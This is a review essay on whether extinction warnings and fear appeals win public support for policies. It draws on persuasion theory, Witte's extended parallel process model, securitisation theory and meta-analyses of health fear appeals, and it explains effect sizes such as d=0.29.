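# Extinction warnings and public support for policy: evidence from fear appeals in climate and security communication

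## What an extinction warning is meant to achieve

An extinction warning is a public statement that some danger could end humanity or civilisation. Scientists, campaigners, officials and companies have issued such warnings about nuclear war, climate change, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence. The AI warnings made worldwide news in the spring of 2023 and returned to the mass media in September 2026. Speakers often pair the warning with a policy, such as a treaty, a tax or a licensing law, and expect fear of the danger to win support for it. International relations scholars study a related practice called securitisation, in which a speaker presents an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside ordinary politics.

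The expectation that fear wins support combines several claims. People have to notice the warning, believe it and become worried. They then have to support a specific policy, keep supporting it when its drawbacks appear, and act, for instance by voting, donating or writing to a legislator. Evidence that a warning had one of these effects does not show that it had the next.

### From attention to action

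Communication researchers have long treated persuasion as a sequence. The social psychologist William McGuire broke it into about a dozen steps. Rice and Atkin (2009), in *Public Communication Campaigns*, list thirteen, from exposure and attention, through comprehension, attitude change and memory, to action and finally encouraging others to act. The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm*, a short summary of McGuire's theory, compares a campaign to a chain that cannot be stronger than its weakest link.

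Suppose that four in five people get past each of the six steps from noticing a warning to acting on it. Only about 26% of the audience would then act. *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model* explains that the planners of VERB, an American campaign to get young people exercising, used McGuire's model to account for this kind of loss. They expected to lose part of the audience at every stage, so they needed very high awareness to get any measurable change in behaviour.

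Kite, Gale and colleagues (2018), in *From awareness to behaviour*, studied Make Healthy Normal, an Australian campaign against obesity, by surveying a panel of adults in New South Wales three times over a year. Just after the television advertising peaked, 35% of respondents recognised the campaign. The evaluation of the campaign's first phase found that it had raised knowledge of exercise guidelines and of the health effects of excess weight, but had no effect on behaviour. Kite and colleagues also tested whether each step from awareness to behaviour predicted the next. Most did, from recognising the advertisements through to trying to exercise more or eat less fast food. Both findings can hold, because people further along the sequence may well be more likely to act even when a campaign moves hardly anyone along it. The results did not fit the sequence perfectly, since people who felt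 confident that they could change were more likely to try, over and above what their stated intentions predicted.

Pollsters use different questions to measure each step from belief to action. *A framework for classifying climate change questions used in public opinion surveys* (Kenny, Geese and colleagues, 2024) sorts items from more than 315 questionnaires into categories that include belief, threat and worry, support for policies, and activism. A respondent can accept that the climate is changing without seeing a threat, or see a threat without worrying much about it. Policy support, meaning stated approval of a specific government measure, is a further step, and it tends to fall when the question mentions a cost, for example that a carbon tax would make driving much more expensive. When asked about their own actions, respondents sometimes misreport what they do to look good.

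Anyone who infers climate concern from behaviour also risks badly overestimating its influence. Kenny and colleagues cite a 2020 Dutch survey in which 78% of drivers said they sometimes left the car at home. Of those, 16% did so to help the environment or climate and 48% for exercise.

The clearest sign that an alarming message can encourage one kind of climate action while discouraging another comes from *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. In this experiment, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries either to one of eleven short climate exercises or to a passage of literature. An exercise designed to provoke negative emotions raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media more than any other. The same exercise appeared to reduce the number of trees that participants earned through a tedious number-checking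 task, in which each completed page paid for a real tree. The exercises that seemed to reduce tree planting were also the longest, so participants may have run out of time for the task rather than been paralysed by fear.

Correlations between people's attitudes are similarly mixed. *Machine learning identifies key individual and nation-level factors predicting climate-relevant beliefs* (2025) found that people who perceived a scientific consensus on climate change were more likely to believe in climate change, but less willing to share information about it and no more likely to take measurable environmental action.

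### Fear appeals, emergency frames and extinction threats

A fear appeal is a message that describes a harm and recommends an action to avoid it. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, divides the typical fear appeal into two parts. The first covers the threat, including its severity (how bad the harm would be) and susceptibility (how likely the harm is to reach the person addressed). The second covers the remedy, including response efficacy (the belief that the recommended action would reduce the danger) and self-efficacy (the belief that one can carry it out).

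*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) quotes or describes several of the following examples from health campaigns. The statement that "one of fourteen women" will develop breast cancer is a general statistic; adding "You also run that risk!" stresses the reader's susceptibility. Telling readers that many women die of the disease stresses its severity. An HIV leaflet that describes condoms as highly protective addresses response efficacy, and adding that they are easy to use consistently addresses self-efficacy.

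In Witte's view, writers of risk messages often leave out the remedy. Audiences may want it more than anything else. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, European authorities tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, an average of 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what measures would protect the public if one happened.

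O'Keefe (2003) argues that researchers should define types of message by their content, not their effects. This is a good reason not to require that a fear appeal frighten people, as some definitions do. Under those definitions, a message that frightened nobody wouldn't count as a fear appeal, so researchers couldn't ask how often fear appeals fail to frighten. This matters in practice because only 71 of the 248 studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled measured fear. From the other 177, a reader can learn what the message contained and what people thought or did afterwards, but not whether the message worried them first.

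An emergency frame is thinner. It is wording that calls a problem an emergency or a crisis, whatever else the message contains. Extinction-threat framing presents a policy as a response to a danger that could end humanity or civilisation. An invented example makes the difference easier to see. Imagine a bill to license laboratories that alter dangerous viruses, and three leaflets in its favour:

- Emergency frame: "Virus research has become an emergency. Parliament should pass the licensing bill."
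- Fear appeal: "A virus that escaped from a laboratory could kill thousands of people, and there is a laboratory of this kind thirty miles from your home. Licensing would halt the riskiest experiments. Writing to your representative takes five minutes."
- Extinction-threat framing: "An altered virus could wipe out humanity. Parliament should pass the licensing bill to prevent it."

The emergency leaflet conveys urgency without naming a harm, and the fear appeal contains all four parts without mentioning extinction. The extinction leaflet describes the most severe harm possible but is vague about everything else. Readers can infer that the end of humanity would include them, but they do not learn how likely it is, why licensing would prevent it, or what one person could do. Under the broad definition, this leaflet is also a fear appeal because it describes a harm and recommends an action,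 and a campaigner could easily combine all three messages. If the extinction leaflet beat the emergency leaflet in a trial, it would be unclear whether the cause was the word "humanity", the mention of any harm at all, or the promise that the bill would work.

Survey researchers do not always need to distinguish between an emergency and a threat to humanity. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, which covers 51,224 people in 60 countries, combined agreement with four statements into one measure of belief, including "Climate change is a global emergency" and "Climate change poses a serious threat to humanity". Answers to the four statements were highly consistent (a score of 0.93, where 1 is the maximum). People who accept one description therefore mostly accept the other, but this does not show whether either wording would change the mind of someone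 who accepts neither.

Efficacy also works differently when the recommended action is a law. Someone warned about skin cancer can buy sunscreen, but protection from laboratory viruses may depend on a law that requires laboratories to be licensed. Response efficacy is then the belief that the law would work, and self-efficacy is the belief that one citizen can help it pass. Self-efficacy of this kind is often weak. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, point out that even people concerned about the climate may do nothing because they think their own actions make no difference. Results from health messages about personal habits may therefore apply only partly to warnings about policy.

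### What an effect size of 0.3 looks like

Researchers who pool experiments usually report effect size d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. Suppose they show one randomly chosen group a warning and another group a neutral text, then ask everyone to rate a policy from 0 (total opposition) to 100 (total support). The neutral group averages 50, the warned group averages 56, and the standard deviation in each is 20. Then

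d = (56 − 50) / 20 = 0.3.

If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the two curves overlap by about 88%. About 62% of the warned group score above the neutral group's average, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. If one person is chosen at random from each group, the warned person will be more supportive about 58% of the time, by the formula in Pearson's *Cohen's d effect size calculator*, and the person from the neutral group will be more supportive about 42% of the time.

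The size of d depends on the spread of scores as much as on the gap. With a standard deviation of 30, the same six-point difference would give a d of only 0.2. *Effect Sizes* (Lakens) gives 0.43 as the median in a large survey of pooled results from psychology. Researchers often call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) calls these values arbitrary and notes that even a d of 0.1 would matter a great deal if it meant a reliable fall in suicides.

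A percentage-point change in a poll instead measures how many people crossed a cut-off. In the same invented data, if a pollster counts everyone above 50 as a supporter, support rises from 50% to 62%, a gain of 12 points. If the pollster counts only strong supporters, those above 80, it rises from about 6.7% to 11.5%, a gain of about 5 points. Opinion moved by the same amount in both cases, and only the cut-off differs. Tannenbaum and colleagues convert yes-or-no results to the same scale as differences in averages by dividing the logarithm of the odds ratio by 1.81. For these two cases, that gives roughly 0.27 and 0.33, both close to the true 0.3.

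This confusion also arises with real results. Vlasceanu and colleagues report that writing a letter to a member of a future generation, their best exercise for policy support, raised support by 2.6%, and that the negative-emotion exercise raised sharing by 12.1%. The first figure is a change in average support on a scale from 0 to 100, while the second is a difference in the proportion of people who chose to share. The two figures therefore don't show that willingness to share moved almost five times as far as support for policy.

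### What each kind of study can show

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who sees the warning, so if the groups differ by more than chance would produce, the warning caused the difference. The usual weakness is that participants read the text because they are asked to and answer questions minutes later. Such a study can provide strong evidence about belief or stated support, but little about whether people would notice the warning in ordinary life or remember it a month later.

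A before-and-after survey measures responses to a warning in its natural setting, but it also picks up the effects of anything else that happened between the measurements. Panels also lose participants over time. For example, 2,259 people answered the first questionnaire about Make Healthy Normal, and 1,113 answered the third. A time series, with many measurements over months or years, is better at separating a jump from an existing trend and can show whether the jump lasted. However, it cannot rule out the possibility that another event in the same week caused the jump.

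Case studies based on memos, drafts, minutes and inquiries can establish what a speaker knew and hoped to achieve, and sometimes what a government did next. However, a memo about persuading the public is not evidence that public opinion changed.

Research also tends to focus on a campaign's early effects, which are the easiest to measure. *The impact of mass-media campaigns on physical activity*, a 2022 survey of 22 earlier reviews, found that eleven reported on awareness or recall and seven on knowledge, attitudes or intentions.

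### Persuasion, truth and honesty

People arguing about extinction warnings often shift between asking whether a warning persuades, whether it is true, and whether it is made honestly. Each question needs its own evidence.

A well-founded warning can fail to persuade people to act. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Surgeon General announced that 80 million American households should test their homes for radon, a natural gas that causes lung cancer. The tests were cheap and the problem was fairly easy to fix. By Witte's account, the public barely responded, because people underestimated how serious radon was and assumed that their own homes had less of it than average. The public's response to a warning doesn't show whether the danger is real, since false alarms can persuade people too.

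Honesty is harder to define. Rice and Atkin, drawing on earlier work on campaign ethics, list truth, completeness and sincerity among the standards for judging a campaign, and exaggeration, omission and appeals to fear among the practices that raise concern. A speaker can meet one standard and fail another, for example by sincerely making a false claim or by describing a real danger without saying how unlikely it is. These concerns also apply to campaigns for good causes. In *The Manipulative Nature of Health Communication Research*, Witte says that the ultimate goal of people in the field is to manipulate others, even though they prefer to call the work education.

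People are especially likely to confuse whether an extinction warning is true with what motivates the speaker, because there is no record of past human extinctions to check the claim against. Critics look at who would profit from the policy and infer that the danger is invented, while supporters see that the speaker is sincere and infer that it is real. Both inferences are unsound, since a company that would gain from a licensing law may be right about the viruses, and a scientist with nothing to gain may overstate the risk in good faith. Judging the danger requires evidence about viruses and laboratories, whereas judging the speaker requires evidence of what they believed at the time and what they chose to leave out. An early draft of the leaflet may be more useful than polls for judging the speaker.

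## Theories of how threat messages work

Theories of threat messages come from psychology and international relations. Psychologists study how people respond to frightening messages, usually about health risks they can reduce on their own. International relations scholars, who developed securitisation theory, study how such messages change what governments can do.

### How much fear is too much

The earliest psychological theories concern how much fear a message causes. In the curvilinear model, which Carl Hovland and Irving Janis helped to develop in the 1950s, moderate fear motivates people to follow advice, but intense fear makes them defensive. They stop reading, avoid similar messages or dismiss the warning as scaremongering. Persuasion therefore rises with fear up to a point and then falls, whereas in the linear model it keeps rising.

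Both models predict that a moderately frightening message will work better than a mild one, so many experiments cannot show which model is right. If a researcher compares two messages and the scarier one works better, it may still have been only moderately scary. Tannenbaum and colleagues argue that a fair test needs at least three levels of fear within the same study, because different researchers may label the same level "moderate" or "low".

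An extinction warning does not necessarily belong at the far right of the graph, where the models disagree. In the curvilinear model, people turn away because a message is too frightening to bear. An extinction warning can describe the worst possible harm without frightening readers much, since they may worry less about the end of humanity than about a lump in the neck.

### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

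Later theories paid more attention to what people believe about the threat and the remedy. In protection motivation theory, which Ronald Rogers proposed in 1975 and revised in 1983, people judge severity, susceptibility, response efficacy, self-efficacy and the drawbacks of the recommended action. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* explains that attitudes should change most when people see both a serious threat and an effective remedy. The theory explains less about what frightened people do when they see no remedy.

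*Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (Witte, 1992) introduced the extended parallel process model to explain why some fear appeals fail. Suppose someone reads that years of sunbathing have put them at risk of skin cancer. They first appraise the threat. If the disease seems trivial, or the risk seems to belong to other people, they stop there and the message has no effect. If the threat seems serious and personal, they become afraid, and the fear motivates them to consider whether sunscreen prevents skin cancer and whether they could use it every day. If the message doesn't cover this, they rely on experience and prior beliefs.

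Readers who think they can avert a threat try to control the danger. After a warning about skin cancer, for example, they use sunscreen, or at least view it more favorably and intend to use it. Readers who think sunscreen is useless, or that it is too late for them, try to control their fear instead. They put the subject out of their minds, deny the risk, or decide that the writer is trying to manipulate them. In Witte's summary, perceived threat determines how strongly people respond, and perceived efficacy determines whether they try to control the danger or their fear.

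In the second appraisal, people compare perceived efficacy with perceived threat. They control the danger as long as efficacy exceeds threat, and switch to controlling their fear at the "critical point" where threat overtakes efficacy. If both are scored from 0 to 10 and the threat rises from 2 to 8, a person with an efficacy score of 9 becomes steadily more willing to act, as in the linear model. A person with a score of 5 becomes more willing until the threat reaches 5 and then gives up, as in the curvilinear model, while a person with a score of 1 gives up almost at once.

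The flexibility of Witte's theory is also a weakness. Threat and efficacy have no common unit, and Witte says only that people weigh them subjectively. Unless researchers fix in advance the critical point at which threat outweighs efficacy, they can explain any result by saying that efficacy was or was not high enough. A stricter test would vary the threat and the remedy separately, then check whether a stronger threat backfires among people who receive no credible remedy.

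### Death, justice and freedom

Terror management theory holds that people manage their anxiety about death by protecting their self-esteem and their faith in their culture's values. Tannenbaum and colleagues draw three predictions from it about messages that mention death. Such messages should work better when they recommend something that raises self-esteem, such as dieting, and worse when they ask people to give up something that raises it, such as tanning. They should also work better after a delay, because people first defend themselves by arguing with the message and only later turn to their self-esteem and long-term goals.

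Dieting and tanning are very different from international treaties, but the first two predictions also apply to treaties if people draw self-esteem from their politics. A reminder of death might then raise support for a treaty among people who are proud of their country's diplomacy and lower it among people who are proud of its independence. Researchers who report only the average change in support could miss both effects, because the increase and the decrease could offset each other.

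The just-world account is another explanation of why people might reject a dire message. The psychologist Melvin Lerner argued that people need to believe the world is fair and that they generally get what they deserve. A warning that a disaster will kill children who did nothing to cause it contradicts this belief, and people can resolve the contradiction by deciding that the disaster isn't coming. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested the idea with climate warnings. Extinction would be an extreme case, since everyone would die regardless of how they had behaved.

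If the just-world explanation is right, dire warnings should provoke the most disbelief among people who strongly believe the world is just, and a hopeful ending should help because innocent people then escape harm. Witte's model also predicts that offering a remedy will help. Researchers therefore cannot distinguish the two explanations just by adding a hopeful ending to a warning. They would also need to measure or alter people's belief in a just world.

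Reactance, a concept Jack Brehm introduced in 1966, is resistance provoked by a message that seems to threaten one's freedom to choose. Telling people "You must never eat meat again" may make steak more attractive to them, even if they accept every fact in the message. Witte treats reactance as a way of controlling fear, and identifies it with the feeling of being manipulated. Brehm's theory does not require fear, so a bossy message about a small risk could provoke more reactance than a polite one about a catastrophe. A campaigner who followed Witte would offer a better remedy, while one who followed Brehm would soften the wording. Softer wording may not be enough to prevent reactance to a law, because the law itself takes away a choice.

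### Securitisation

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitisation theory most fully in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. In this theory, a speaker says that an object, such as a state or a nation, is threatened and asks an audience to accept extraordinary measures to save it. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* calls the claim only a "securitising move" if the audience rejects it.

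Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* compares calling something a security problem to making a promise or naming a ship. In each case, the speaker does something by saying it. A speaker who calls something a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary. The theory doesn't depend on whether the danger is real, so it applies equally to a government that exposes a real plot and to one that invents one.

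Audience acceptance is the least precise part of the theory. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, quotes the 1998 book's rule that an issue is securitised "only if and when the audience accepts it as such", but finds no clear way to tell when this has happened. Whether an audience has accepted the threat can also depend on which audience is considered. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public but won Parliament's agreement.

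Public opinion was also inconclusive in the United States in 2019. *Incorporating Emotion into Securitisation Studies* (McGillen, 2021) describes how President Trump presented migration across the Mexican border as a matter of life and death and asked for $5.7 billion for a barrier. He declared a national emergency and sent more than 4,000 troops to the border. In a poll that year, 51% of respondents saw an escalating security crisis and 49% favoured a new barrier.

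Wæver thinks it is often better to return an issue to ordinary politics, an aim he sums up as "less security, more politics!" Once leaders call something a security problem, they can claim powers that others find hard to contest. The communist governments of Eastern Europe linked public order to the survival of the system, which gave them a pretext to act against people who pushed for change. Western supporters of détente tried to calm fears about the system's survival so that both sides could negotiate over change.

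Wæver makes a similar case about the environment. Environmental damage is usually a by-product of other activities rather than an attack, but the language of security encourages people to look for an outside enemy and overlook their own contribution. It also favours centralised state action, when it may be more effective to make producers and consumers pay for the damage they cause. Buzan argues in favour of the security label that it mobilises people and signals urgency, and Wæver agrees that it dramatises the problem effectively. But he objects to the kind of policy that follows, so evidence that alarming language wins support would not answer his objection.

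### When the threatened object is humanity

Wæver also argues that security has little meaning apart from the state. In *Existential Security* (2020), the political scientist Nathan Sears tried to give it such a meaning by proposing a framework for security policy centred on the survival of humanity.

Nathan Sears's doctoral dissertation asked why states so often fail to take extraordinary action against threats to everyone. According to its abstract, reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, no world authority can speak for humanity, so the outcome depends on the great powers. Their leaders can regard a dangerous technology as a threat to all, which makes agreement possible, or as a weapon that a rival might get first. Which view prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups influence the state, and what leaders believe about the threats.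 Sears applied this argument to attempts to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and AI since 2014.

Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, admired this work but doubted that the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, because the Soviet Union cheated and launched the largest biological weapons programme ever. This objection also matters for campaigners, since winning a treaty does not necessarily remove the danger.

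Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, instead connect these failures with ideas about time, because an existential warning implies that humanity's future could be finite. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of a 2026 journal article that builds on Sears's work, emphasises how early leaders recognise the threat. When the atomic bomb was new, scientists and politicians disagreed about how dangerous it was. Harry Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time most people recognised the danger, states had come to rely on the bomb, and eliminating it had become difficult.

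Wæver's argument would lead us to expect leaders to turn warnings about humanity into warnings about rival states. Sears concluded that policymakers needed a different idea of security. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether Sears's proposal would safeguard humanity or globalise power. This is Wæver's worry on a larger scale.

### A warning and a treaty

Imagine that a group of scientists announces that a new technology could end humanity. They call for a treaty under which every country would stop developing it and admit foreign inspectors. A teacher reads about this in a newspaper.

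In Witte's model, she first appraises the threat. If extinction seems very unlikely or centuries away, she will turn the page. If she takes the warning seriously, she considers the remedy. Because the remedy is a treaty, her sense of efficacy depends on several beliefs:

- She is able to write to her representative or join a march. Political scientists call this internal political efficacy.
- Politicians would respond, which is external political efficacy.
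- She and enough other people could succeed together, which psychologists call collective efficacy.
- The treaty would reduce the danger. This is response efficacy, and it depends on whether rival states would sign and whether inspectors could catch cheats.

Suppose someone reading an extinction warning thinks that a treaty would halve the danger, and that her letter supporting it would raise its chance of passing by one in a million. She would then expect the letter to reduce the danger by one part in two million. If efficacy means the effect of a person's own action, Witte's model predicts that almost everyone who takes an extinction warning seriously will end up controlling their fear rather than the danger. If it means what a large movement could achieve, many more people could feel able to control the danger.

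Attitudes to nuclear war fit the gloomier prediction. According to the summary of the 2026 article, many Americans and Russians have told pollsters that they have a sizeable chance of dying in a nuclear war, but most do not name it among their country's biggest problems. In 1986, Howard Schuman and colleagues suggested that this was because people saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future and felt they could do nothing about it. In Witte's terms, the first belief lowers perceived threat and the second lowers efficacy.

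To support a treaty in a poll, people only have to believe that it would work, but to write a letter about it, they also have to believe that they are able to help. A warning might therefore raise policy support without making anyone more likely to act. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) found in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* that assurances about the remedy strengthened fear appeals, while assurances about people's own ability did not. This is another reason to treat the two beliefs separately.

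Stated support is also hard to classify. Witte counts a change of attitude as danger control, but the teacher might approve of the treaty, feel that someone is dealing with the problem, and stop thinking about it. Witte lists angry protests by a nuclear reactor's neighbours as fear control, although protest is one of the main ways citizens influence the law. For policies, whether a response could help to change the law would be a more useful test than whether the person was angry or calm.

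In securitisation theory, the teacher may not be the audience that matters. The scientists are the speakers, humanity is the threatened object, and the most extraordinary measure is opening a country's laboratories to foreign inspectors. Several governments have to sign the treaty, and their legislatures may have to ratify it. Any of them could accept the warning but reject the treaty. For instance, a defence minister might be persuaded that the technology is deadly and conclude that her country must have it first, which would make the treaty less likely. If governments did adopt the treaty through the usual debates and votes, it might not count as securitisation, an outcome Wæver would probably welcome.

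McGillen tested ideas from both fields in four experiments. Messages that raised fear and then reduced it were the most effective at making people see a security threat and support a response. Messages that left people afraid were associated with more defensive reactions and less support, as Witte's model would predict. This link may not be causal, since people who distrusted the message may have been harder to reassure. The existential fear that terror management theory describes had no detectable effect.

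The table applies each theory to extinction warnings and gives a result that would count against it.

| Theory | Prediction | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear model | The more frightening the warning, the more it persuades | The strongest of three warnings persuades less than the middle one |
| Curvilinear model | A very frightening warning persuades less than a moderate one | The strongest of three warnings persuades most |
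| Protection motivation theory | Support rises most when both the threat and the remedy seem strong | A credible remedy adds nothing to a serious threat |
| Extended parallel process model | A strong threat backfires without a credible remedy | Strong threats persuade even people who see no remedy |
| Terror management theory | Mentioning death strengthens existing loyalties, and helps more after a delay | Mentioning death makes no difference, even later |
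| Just-world account | Dire warnings cause most disbelief among people who think the world is fair | Belief in a fair world makes no difference |
| Reactance | Commands and restrictions provoke resistance, even without fear | Polite and bossy versions do equally well |
| Securitisation theory | Extraordinary measures depend on an audience accepting the threat | Governments take such measures without any relevant audience's acceptance |
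| Sears's theory | Warnings about humanity fail when leaders fear rivals more | Great powers agree on strict controls despite intense rivalry |

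## Pooled experiments on fear appeals

Psychologists have tested these theories since the 1950s, mostly with health warnings. Many of the experiments involve fewer than a hundred people, which is too few to measure a small effect well. Researchers therefore combine them in a meta-analysis, which averages the results and gives more weight to more precise ones. The 2015 meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues covers 127 articles, 248 separate samples and 27,372 people.

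### An average effect of 0.29

Each experiment compared people who saw a more frightening message with people who saw a milder warning, a neutral text or nothing. Tannenbaum and colleagues combined all the available measures of attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one figure per sample. On average, the more frightening message moved people towards its recommendation by d = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). The team found no sign that researchers had held back disappointing results.

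In *There is something to fear* (2015), a University of Illinois news release about the study, co-author Dolores Albarracín called the effect small and said that fear appeals were no panacea. She also said that a fear appeal "more than doubles the probability of change", which overstates the effect. By the team's own conversion formula, a d of 0.29 multiplies the odds of change by about 1.7. If 10% of people would have booked a cancer screening anyway, an average fear appeal would raise that to about 16%.

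The results also varied widely. In one sample of 52 smokers, the more frightening message backfired badly (d = −1.57), while in an unpublished study of a vaccine against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, it was highly persuasive (d = 3.01). Small samples produce some extreme results by chance, but the team estimated that about 85% of the variation reflected real differences between studies. By a rough calculation from their figures, the true effects have a standard deviation of a little over 0.4, which would put about a quarter of them below zero if they follow a bell curve.

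The team's conclusion that there are "no identified circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire therefore means that no type of message, behaviour or audience they examined had a reliably negative average effect. A particular campaign could still do harm, and its planners might not be able to tell in advance.

It is also unclear how much of the persuasion came from fear. In the 71 samples where researchers measured fear, the messages raised it by one standard deviation (d = 1.00) but moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by only 0.30. Tannenbaum and colleagues note that the messages may also have caused disgust or anger, which could explain some of the effect. The gap between fear and persuasion appears larger in road safety. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) found a correlation of 0.64 between threatening messages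 and fear, equivalent to a d of about 1.7. Yet the 27 driving samples in the larger pool had an average persuasive effect of only 0.11, with an interval that included zero.

### Which predictions held

Tannenbaum and colleagues tested 16 predictions from the theories. Five held, two held in part and nine failed. The table gives the comparisons that matter most for extinction warnings.

| Type of fear appeal | Average d | 95% interval | Samples |
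| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says that the remedy works or is easy to carry out | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Gives no such assurance | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Stresses both severity and susceptibility | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 78 |
| Stresses susceptibility only | 0.43 | 0.08 to 0.79 | 20 |
| Stresses severity only | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 125 |
| Stresses neither | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.27 | 17 |
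| Recommends a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommends a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |

Messages that included assurances about the remedy had twice the effect of messages that didn't. But messages without assurances still persuaded people a little, which counts against the stronger claim that a threat backfires when no remedy is stated.

The severity-only row most closely matches extinction warnings that convey little more than how bad the danger is. These messages improved attitudes and intentions. Their effect on behaviour was uncertain (−0.08 to 0.42), so they might do nothing or work about as well as other fear appeals. Messages that stressed both severity and susceptibility did change behaviour (0.24 to 0.63). A campaigner who wants people to act would therefore do better to also explain how likely the danger is to reach them, if there is evidence for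 the claim.

A fair test of the linear and curvilinear models requires at least three levels of fear, which only 21 samples included. In these, highly frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05). This supports neither model, although the interval from −0.34 to 0.24 is compatible with both. Bigsby and Albarracín add that more recent studies, which follow changes within the same person instead of comparing groups, do find a curvilinear relationship. If the result from comparing groups holds, a campaigner would gain little by replacing a moderately frightening description with a highly frightening one.

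The fifth successful prediction was that fear appeals would work better on women. The effect rose by about 0.03 for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of women in a sample. Effects were not reliably larger for screening tests than for preventive habits, for East Asian samples than for Western ones, or for people who had not yet started to change their behavior than for those who had.

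Most of these comparisons are between different studies, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment would be. For example, a message recommending vaccination might outperform one recommending exercise because vaccination is a one-time action or because it is widely believed to work.

### Messages that mention death

Extinction warnings are about death, and participants in 89 of the 248 samples saw a message that used the word "death." Tannenbaum and colleagues used those 89 samples to test terror management theory's three predictions about self-esteem and delay, and found no support for any of them.

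Still, all three comparisons were in the direction the theory predicts. When a message asked people to give up a source of self-esteem, the average effect was −0.11 if it mentioned death and 0.48 if it did not, but these figures come from only 18 and 6 samples, respectively. Among messages that mentioned death, the effect was 0.16 on the same day and 0.35 after more than two weeks. The team treated two averages as different only if their confidence intervals did not overlap. This is a strict test, but a second method led to the same conclusions. The largest test of terror management theory therefore did not support it, but did not clearly refute it either. In practice, mentioning death neither made fear appeals much stronger nor, on average, stopped them from working.

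The deaths in these messages were mostly the reader's own, from cancer, HIV or a car crash. One 1965 experiment, by Powell, comes a little closer to extinction by comparing threats to the listener (an effect of −0.52), the listener's family (0.84) and the nation (0.01). Each comparison involved fewer than 30 people, so each figure could easily be off by 0.7, and the results don't establish that people act for their families but not for their country.

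### Why reviewers disagree

According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. Researchers disagree almost as sharply, even though they read much the same literature.

Witte and Allen (2000) concluded from a meta-analysis that fear appeals work, but only when the audience also receives a message about efficacy. In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) tested that condition more strictly, including only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately, in every combination, and measured behaviour. Six studies qualified. A stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and greater efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (d = 0.71). They advised campaigners to use threats only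 after pilot studies had shown that the campaign raises efficacy.

In 2014, the same three researchers and a colleague reviewed sixty years of research, including six meta-analyses. They concluded that information about coping, especially about people's own ability to act, promotes protective behaviour more than threatening information does, and they suggested that campaigners consider methods other than fear appeals.

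A small experiment on bulimia helps explain how reviewers can report the same data accurately but disagree about whether fear appeals work. Smalec and Klingle tried to persuade people with the disorder to seek help. A stronger threat made them more likely to do so when the message said that getting help would be easy (d = 1.40), but less likely when it said that getting help would be difficult (d = −0.60). Each comparison included only 22 people, so both estimates are imprecise. A reviewer who averages them will report a positive effect of 0.40, while one who separates them will report that threats work only when efficacy is high, meaning that the recommended action seems easy.

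The reviewers also define low efficacy differently. Tannenbaum and colleagues asked whether a message contained an assurance about the remedy. Someone who reads a tetanus warning without one may still be confident that the vaccine works. But in some experiments that vary efficacy, the low-efficacy group reads that the remedy is unreliable or hard to carry out. A threat could easily make a message more persuasive to people who were given no assurance but not to people who were told the remedy has these problems.

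Pooled results also depend on which outcomes are included. Far more studies can be pooled if the outcomes include attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* systematically reviewed 54 articles, 42 of them published between 2020 and 2024. It found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions and encouraged people to spread the message. Only one of the 54 articles measured vaccination itself. In that study, people who saw a flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to get the vaccine if the flipchart included a fear appeal.

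In *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018), Kok, Peters and colleagues concluded that the existing evidence does not support positive effects of fear appeals at all. White and Albarracín (2018), in *Investigating Belief Falsehood*, replied that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. The larger pool of experiments supports White and Albarracín on this point, at least for messages that stress both severity and susceptibility. The critics have a stronger case when they say that few studies have tested threat and efficacy together, but that shortage also weakens their own conclusion, because six experiments cannot establish much. In a later response, the critics wrote that both sides agreed that threats have at best small effects on people with low efficacy, unless something else raises that efficacy.

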